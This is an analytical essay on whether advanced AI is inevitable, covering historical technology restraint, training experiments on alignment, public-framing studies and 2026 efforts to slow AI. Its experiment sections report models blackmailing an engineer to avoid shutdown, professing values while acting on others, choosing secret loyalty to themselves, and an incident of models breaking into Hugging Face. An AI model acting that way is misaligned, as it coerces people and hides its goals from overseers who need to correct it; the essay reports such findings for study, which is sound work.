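A developer who would rather build dangerous AI than leave it to a rival assumes that somebody will build it whatever anyone decides. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend that assumption with history in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

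Inventors often arrive at the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that never met have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and the number zero, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years.

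Barnett and colleagues add examples of failed attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. They don't count the decline of nuclear power as a success for restraint, because coal and gas can replace a reactor. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test because nothing else could do the same job, and many countries built them.

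### How often people invent the same thing twice

The argument from simultaneous invention is a century old. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922) and thought further research would find many more. Robert Merton, also a sociologist, thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining.

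Such a list shows that coincidences happen but not how often, because it omits inventions that had only one inventor. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects estimates of the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in one database, separate teams had worked on the same thing in 2.9% of cases. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who had invented something first involved about 0.02% of patents.

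If the discoverer of an idea drops it and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Isolation has caused similar delays. Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely touched, and after the Cold War one of them helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

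But Clancy finds that independent discovery is more common for ideas that people know will be big, and AI is certainly one of those. His figures are therefore weaker evidence against determinism about AI than against determinism as a general law of invention.

A better objection comes from the sociologists' own statement of the theory. According to *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues write mostly about the first condition, pointing out that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020 and that OpenAI trained it two years later. But by 2020 OpenAI already had a billion dollars from Microsoft to spend on the problem. Attention depends on money, careers and law,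 all of which people can change.

### Whether, when and how

Determinists tend to combine three claims: that somebody will invent a technology, that it will arrive at roughly a certain time, and that people will use it in a certain way. Most of the replies to Mechanize refute only one of these claims.

The start-up founder Luke Drago calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago writes that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built long paved roads. This is good evidence about how societies use technology, but it doesn't show that invention is a matter of choice, since they did invent the wheel. His other examples concern timing. People lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years, and nobody matched an ancient Greek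 astronomical computer until the fourteenth century. Drago argues that if determinists answer that the concrete eventually came back, their thesis is unfalsifiable, because they can call any missing technology late. Barnett and colleagues say something like this about human cloning, which they call a counterexample that seems genuine but is only one generation old.

Solar and wind power are better evidence for Drago's case. Governments subsidised them for decades before they could compete with coal. Somebody would probably have made cheap solar panels eventually, but how much coal people burn in the meantime depends on how soon that happens.

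In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees with Mechanize on more points than Drago does. Keller thinks that the way people produce things shapes their societies. Rice, for example, needs shared irrigation, so it produces different communities from wheat. But two routes to the same end can differ enormously. Keller thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, yet Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller also considers the harm that delay causes, including the deaths in road accidents that will occur while unions fight self-driving cars.

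*Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people will automate work and that technology follows laws of its own, but argues that who owns it, and so who benefits, is still open. The essay was a reply to a colleague who had put more weight on individuals at decisive moments. Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of such an individual. In 1983 this Soviet officer correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. It was too late by then to prevent nuclear missiles from existing, but people could still decide whether to fire them.

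Barnett and colleagues concede in passing that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They deny only that people can forgo one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, a much narrower claim than the one about the stream. How much this concession matters depends on the danger. Regulating use could help against gradual disempowerment, but on the escape view only delay would help much.

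### Competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that determinists are more likely to be right about large societies over long periods. In his account, people have a good deal of freedom over technology on a small scale and in the short run, but military and economic competition pushes large societies down similar paths over time, even if nobody wants the result. A state that refuses a useful weapon or machine may lose wars and markets to states that adopt it, or it may copy them to avoid losing. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that countries take up new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

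Japan's Tokugawa rulers suppressed firearms for about 250 years, though historians disagree about how strictly. The rulers had beaten their rivals at home and had few enemies abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades. Keller mentions the Amish as people who have resisted modern machinery, but they don't need to defend their own borders.

Dafoe's mechanism also suggests that better coordination would weaken it. As in the game between two developers, a rival may gain less from racing if everyone can see and punish it. Kulveit objects that Mechanize treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, although the trend is towards more coordination.

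If Dafoe is right, the more competitive advantage a technology confers, the harder people should find it to give up. Four cases test this, two from medicine and biology and two from war.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists worldwide to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. Experiments that looked more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition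 of its grants.

The pause in recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. The NIH began relaxing its rules within three years, as the feared accidents failed to happen, so the restrictions mostly caused delay and inconvenience. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, to find a secure enough room. Because of contamination, the team got the rat gene instead. Genentech, a new company, succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover.

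Nobody inspected laboratories systematically. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of it from a journalist at *Science*.

Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily before anyone gets hurt. It is poor evidence that they will give up something valuable, because they stopped for less than a year and before the biotechnology industry existed (Genentech opened in 1976).

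### Human germline editing

Germline editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo so that later generations inherit the change. CRISPR, the tool that made it practical, dates from 2012, but some bans are older. A 1997 European convention prohibits the practice, and since 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering a trial. When Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020, they found 75 countries that prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it.

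The known breach came in 2018, when twin girls were born from embryos edited by He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen who hoped to make children resistant to HIV. A reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a Chinese registry and published the story days before a conference where he planned to present his work. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans and had not alerted the authorities. By the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, a third edited child had been born.

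Most families lose little from the restraint, because couples who risk passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Any competitive advantage would also be slow to appear, since an enhanced child takes twenty years to grow up. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about cloning. No country will lose a war by waiting, so this case fits Dafoe's account but provides little evidence about AI.

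### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought germs were unreliable on the battlefield and added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it had no inspectors.

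The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 the leadership set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, largely to apply the new genetic methods to weapons. While Paul Berg was asking biologists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, Soviet officials were preparing to use the same techniques on germs such as the plague bacterium. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. Nixon had in fact ended the American offensive programme, but the Soviet Union had no way to check.

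Western governments had hints of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat and some American experts believed them. The first detailed inside account came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

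The convention may still have done some good, because it made these weapons shameful, and no state now openly claims to have them. But the case is evidence against relying on a treaty alone to restrain AI. The programme continued despite a ban, a fatal accident and years of suspicion, and outsiders learned its extent only because an insider talked.

### Nuclear weapons

Nobody managed to prevent the invention of the atomic bomb, and a warning helped bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts that Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, warning him that such bombs were possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did. When it became clear in late 1944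 that Germany had never made a sustained effort to build one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed and finished the bomb.

Restraint has worked far better against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and in 2025 nine countries had nuclear weapons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimates in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten states have built their own bombs, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the programmes therefore never produced a bomb.

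Barnett and colleagues can answer that many of these states had a substitute for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and Sweden had NATO countries next door when it gave up its plans. That is fair, but an alliance is a political arrangement, made partly to remove the reason for building bombs. It is also a burden on the guarantor and on states that later doubt the guarantee. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it.

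Nuclear inspectors have a mixed record. In 1992 they compared samples from North Korea with its declarations and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, but they could not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006. They missed most of Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and an Iranian exile group made Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz public in 2002. Still, the nuclear case is the only one of the four where outsiders routinely measure a physical material. It also goes furthest against Dafoe's mechanism, because dozens of governments did without the most powerful weapon ever made.

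### What people have paid for restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Safety rules have made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but medical ethics boards rarely allow such trials.

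Some of this restraint was probably a mistake, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Its researchers are interested in how social norms could outweigh such large financial incentives. If a drug company secretly infected volunteers, it would be fined, and doctors and the public would also stop dealing with it. Norms can also be fragile. The taboo on geoengineering research lasted about three decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Two years later, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

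The main doubt about these cases is whether anyone stood to earn much from the technology. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no company can charge for it, and a vaccine maker might have earned little extra by finishing a month early. Even a trillion dollars of benefit may not motivate anyone in particular if it is spread across the world. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make.

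### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked in a 2000 *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", whether people should give up some research altogether. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because small groups could make products that copied themselves, and that defences would not keep up. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, meaning limits on developing the technologies that are too dangerous. He was encouraged by Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. To check that people complied, he wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and a code of ethics that would oblige scientists to report one another.

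Kurzweil, whose ideas had first alarmed Joy, replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that these technologies come from thousands of small and mostly beneficial steps, so stopping them would mean stopping nearly all technical progress. He thought only a totalitarian state could enforce such a ban, and that it would drive the work underground, into the hands of the least responsible people. He did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can reproduce in the wild.

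The two agreed more than this suggests. In October 2005 they co-wrote an article in the *New York Times* condemning the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome, which they compared to publishing the design of an atomic bomb.

Kurzweil's argument is strong against a ban on "robotics" but weak against a ban on one kind of nanomachine. He did not consider closely enough a narrow ban on something very profitable. The nuclear treaty can restrict enriched uranium in great detail without turning its members into police states because enrichment takes large plants that few businesses need. Whether a limit on advanced AI would be intrusive therefore depends on what inspectors would have to look at.

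### How AI compares

The table gives a rough judgement of each case at the time when people tried to restrain it.

| | Expected profit | Ease of detection | Possible developers | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Uncertain | Low | Many laboratories | Uncertain |
| Germline editing | Small so far | Low before a birth | Many clinics | None soon |
| Biological weapons | None | Very low | Many states | Modest for nuclear powers |
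| Nuclear weapons | None | Fairly high | A few dozen states | Very high |
| Most advanced AI | Very large | High for data centres, low for their use | A handful of companies | High |

AI differs from the four technologies most in profit. It earns money at every stage, and none of the four had companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars behind it when the restraint began. Maas finds that governments and companies have more easily abandoned projects that took a long time, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way.

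AI resembles two of the earlier cases in how easily it can be detected. Training a leading model takes a great deal of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, which makes it a bit like enriching uranium. But a finished model is a computer file, which a thief can copy as easily as the encryption software of the 1990s. AI Impacts points out that even when a data centre is visible, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear reactor can only be built deliberately.

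An agreement should be easier to reach while there are only a few leading developers. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a rule that covers five companies this year might have to cover fifty later. Military value makes agreement harder, because the competition Dafoe describes is strongest where governments expect a decisive advantage. The history of nuclear weapons shows that restraint is possible even then, though only with inspectors, alliances and threats.

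The table leaves out how much harm a single failure of restraint could do. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, and the world has survived ten countries building the bomb. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody, in which case a regime as successful as the nuclear one would still fail. This matters a great deal on the escape view. A weaker precedent is enough for people who mainly want time, whether for safety research or for the public to decide. Most proposals to pause AI are for a delay of this kind, and delays have a better historical record than permanent refusals.

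### Which cases people count

Anyone looking for examples of failed or successful restraint can find them. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis. His list has the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 simultaneous discoveries and inventions, because neither includes a count of the cases that went the other way. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon, but only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

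Determinism looks more convincing because people tend to remember the technologies that were built and forget those that were not. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but few people know that its co-inventor Edward Teller also planned a bomb, never built, that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that historians can easily mistake a decision not to build a technology for proof that it would never have worked. Determinists can also choose examples that are easy to copy, such as books, machine designs and software.

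Lists of technologies that people chose to hold back tend to include some that were not good enough. Maas includes the electric car, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. But the batteries of the time were also heavy and ran down quickly, and it would be odd to call a failure for those reasons restraint.

Secret breaches are even harder to allow for, because they look like compliance until someone discovers them. A historian listing successful bans in 1988 might well have included the ban on biological weapons, a year before Vladimir Pasechnik defected and revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.

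## Experiments on how descriptions of AI change people and models

Experimenters can give different descriptions of a technology to different groups and compare the results. History doesn't allow this comparison because each case happened only once. Several experiments have measured parts of f, the effect of a published forecast on the thing it predicts. A description of AI may change the outcome by persuading people, as O'Sullivan and Jedlička suppose. It may also do so by entering the text that companies use to train the next model.

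### Training models on good and bad stories about AI

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes decades of science fiction about murderous computers and many research papers on how AI might deceive its makers. If a model learns from these stories and papers how an AI usually behaves, it might behave that way itself when told that it is an AI.

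*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable values, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AI systems giving in to a temptation to misbehave for one model, and resisting it for the other.

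The test had 4,174 questions, each with a short scenario and two possible actions. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions, with thousands of documents for each. Tice and colleagues based the other 1,503 questions on a textbook and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model, before any training as an assistant, chose the misaligned action, meaning the one its developers would not want.

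| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect, which carried over to questions that no document had covered, so the model had not just memorised answers. The bad stories added six points on the matching questions and nothing on the others. Removing existing writing about AI cut misaligned answers by 14 and 18 points (second row), which is the best evidence that such writing makes models worse. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the improvement may have come from knowing less about AI in general, not from reading about fewer villainous AIs.

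All four models then went through the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good stories. The model given extra bad stories also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model already has a clear idea of it. This result counts against the view that warnings about dangerous AI will produce dangerous AI. However, the researchers' forum post, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their earlier rates and made the one given bad stories worse again, which suggests that the assistant training had hidden what the models learned first without erasing it.

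Choosing between two written options is also very different from taking action. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests with long tasks and tools.

### Repeating the experiment at AI companies

In March 2026 OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on the same documents, then on mathematics and coding. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that on the original questions the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but both effects were smaller. In more realistic conversations, there was mostly no consistent difference between the two kinds of document, and models trained on either kind behaved at least as well as one trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, with chances to cheat on coding tasks or secretly break rules, their average scores did not differ significantly.

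Two months later Anthropic reported a success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a model read company emails showing that it was about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair. Without the new training, the model blackmailed him 65% of the time. Training on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories of admirable AI systems cut this to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

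The companies' later training may explain much of the difference. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI left out safety training to see the effect of the documents alone. Anthropic's documents also described one character in depth, including its reasons and state of mind. Good stories may therefore make safety training work better but be unable to replace it. This is a guess, since neither company tried the other's method.

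Anthropic made a stronger claim in public, telling Euronews (2026) that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments show that good stories reduce blackmail, but this doesn't prove that bad stories caused it. The claim has some further support, because Claude behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were falling back on what it had read about AI systems in general. A direct test would require training a model without such text. The claim is also an example of framing, because it puts the blame on the people who wrote the stories and not on the company that chose to train on them.

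### How easily later training overrides the stories

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about a charter that shares out work fairly, then on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. When the fairest crew was no longer the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

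The result is less strange than it sounds, even though the 164 examples were only 2% of the total. The other 98% fitted both motives, so only these examples showed which one to follow, and they all favored the same one. Real training data is full of such hints, though, and developers don't know where most of them are. More worryingly, the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a company that only interviewed its models would have missed the change.

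*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method for stopping models from giving risky advice by default. Putting a special invented word in the model's instructions brought the behaviour back, so the method had not removed it.

Models can also pick up bad habits from stories that don't mention AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, models took on more traits from characters who resembled the assistant, for example by being helpful. Removing all stories about killer robots from the training text would therefore still leave many stories that could teach models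 bad behavior.

### Would the effects carry over to the largest models?

There is little evidence on the effect of model size. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, written as if by the future assistant and based on a list of values. They compared adding the comments from the start of pretraining with adding them only near the end. Starting early gave better results on a test of moral dilemmas, by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 points in one with 3 billion. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so it is unclear whether its size or the extra text explains the larger gain, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Tice and colleagues had found that adding good stories late worked almost as well as adding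 them throughout, with misaligned answers 15% of the time when the stories were added late and 13% when they were added throughout.

Results from larger models don't settle the matter. Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples could override the documents at every model size they compared, from 12 billion to 110 billion parameters. Anthropic has used its methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

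These experiments give people who hold the choice view a good argument. A model's character depends partly on what its developers decide to train it on, so forecasters can't treat it as a fixed property of the technology. People who hold the escape view can accept this and still point to the model that kept endorsing the charter while choosing the cheaper crew. They have warned for years that a system might express the right values but act on different ones.

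None of these experiments tested a system that could override its developers. The researchers could retrain or delete every model afterwards, and testing one they couldn't would have meant actually losing control of it. The results are therefore relevant to the escape argument's second premise, that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals, but they can't show whether a much more capable system would defeat attempts to correct it.

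### Telling people that AI is a race

The closest randomised test of how talk of a race affects people is old. The research centre GovAI published it in January 2019, after a survey of 2,000 American adults. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the two countries. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

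- A national security official said America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk said the race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and added that AI should serve all of humanity.

The survey then asked whether America should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but it did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The official's call to stay ahead had little effect on either answer.

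It is hard to say why Musk's article worked when Hawking's, with the same warning of war, did not. Luck is one possibility. Three articles and two questions make six tests, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. A more basic limit is that the experiment can't show whether talk of a race does harm, because even the people who read no article had just been told that a race was beginning. It can only compare the effects of saying different things about a race.

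### Telling people that AI is inevitable or dangerous

No published experiment appears to have told some people that advanced AI is inevitable and others that it is a choice, and then compared their support for regulation, a slowdown or a treaty. Some large experiments have covered other topics. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests on 7,867 American adults, using messages about bias in AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects.

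Menon and Zhang ran the nearest test of inevitability, telling some of 2,440 American adults that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that these people predicted automation somewhat sooner but that their policy preferences were "essentially unchanged". This is evidence against the idea that a nearer date makes people demand action. But "soon" is different from "inevitable", since someone can expect AI in two years unless governments stop it. O'Sullivan worries that people who think nothing can stop AI will give up trying, which this experiment didn't test. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving everyone the same article about superintelligence, with one sentence saying either that it will come whatever governments do or that it will come only if they allow it.

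Researchers have studied descriptions of AI as dangerous more, though mostly with weaker designs. In a pilot study with 42 participants, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* found that a story about an AI-driven national conflict raised the estimated chance of the United States and China jointly pausing AI development from 13% to 19%. In the version of the earlier two-developer game where trust could help, slowing down made sense only if the other side was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The study is too small to establish that the six-point rise is real, and even if it is, 19% is too far below that threshold to change a developer's decision.

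Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about human extinction ranked lowest. The ranking can help a campaigner choose a slogan, but it doesn't show that any of the messages persuades people, because one would rank first even if they all persuaded no one.

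Real events may persuade people better than warnings do. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July 2026 in which conservatives were unconvinced by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. For the August groups, it replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports "a sizable persuasive effect". However, Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The July participants also supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, campaigners can win support for some of the rules that would help to control superintelligence without first convincing people that it could be catastrophic.

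*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found across seven countries that people who think AI is very risky tend to support regulation more. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may both worry about AI and like rules. If so, making other people more afraid of AI would not necessarily increase their support for regulation.

### From opinions to policy

Changes in poll answers may never affect legislation, but one experiment came closer to lawmaking by studying legislators. In late 2021, researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. They randomly varied whether the email told a story or gave expert information. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the stories mattered as much as the expert information. The experiment measured what legislators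 did rather than what they said, but showing interest in a webinar is probably far less risky for them than voting to restrict a profitable industry.

Supporters of the choice view can reasonably say that small effects add up. Most of these experiments gave people one short message, but people hear about AI every day, and a shift of a few points can decide a close vote. Someone who holds the escape view can accept all of this, but only for the time before anyone builds a system that people can't correct.

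## Observed cases: attempts to slow or direct AI, and systems that exceeded their instructions

Between 2023 and December 2026, researchers, companies and governments repeatedly said they wanted AI to develop more slowly or under tighter control. Signing an open letter or telling a pollster that AI should slow down takes little effort, but if the choice view is right, some of these statements should have changed what people did next. A few did, although it is often hard to judge what would have happened without them.

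### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories, who wanted time to put safety measures in place, included the prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who supported the letter, according to the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Three years later the newspaper Dawn wrote that researchers who had urged a pause "had little success".

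Two months after the pause letter, the leaders of all the major AI companies did sign the statement about extinction that alarmed António Guterres. That statement contained a warning but no call for restrictions.

The letter's failure is weak evidence about pauses in general, because nobody had the means to verify the pause as the signatories wanted, and no government threatened to enforce it. Each company would have had to trust rivals whose work it couldn't see. The institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence had the same weakness. It attracted more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety, but the companies continued their work.

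In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to start training a model until it could be sure of having good enough safeguards. Nolan reported that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. Kaplan may be right, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise. A pledge that a company can cancel once it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence for forecasters.

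### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that it alarmed banks and software companies. Anthropic instead started Project Glasswing, which used the model to find flaws in important software so that people could repair them. According to Anthropic, the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and repairing them became the slow part of the work.

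As intended, the decision changed who got the ability first, but it didn't keep the ability scarce for long. By July Anthropic had released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and US officials had concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public, and it set a record on Epoch's index.

A company acting alone can delay a capability only for as long as its lead over the next company. If it is four months ahead and holds a model back for a year, defenders get four months to prepare before a rival's model can do the same. Those months may still be valuable, since a flaw stays fixed once repaired. Anthropic's decision therefore did more good than an equal delay would do against a danger that nobody can fix in advance.

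### An option to slow down

Anthropic made a broader proposal in *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay that also contains its measurements of AI-assisted research. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow the most advanced AI development or halt it for a while, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

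In their essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark offer the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But they point out that such arrangements took decades to build, and write, "We don't have that long." They think a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was in front.

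Many news outlets reported this as a call for a pause. According to the headline of Nolan's article, Anthropic was urging "a global pause on development". ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, objected that Anthropic had not called for a pause. It considered the wording deliberately vague and pointed out that Anthropic was still openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. The essay's only definite promise was to organise discussions and publish the results.

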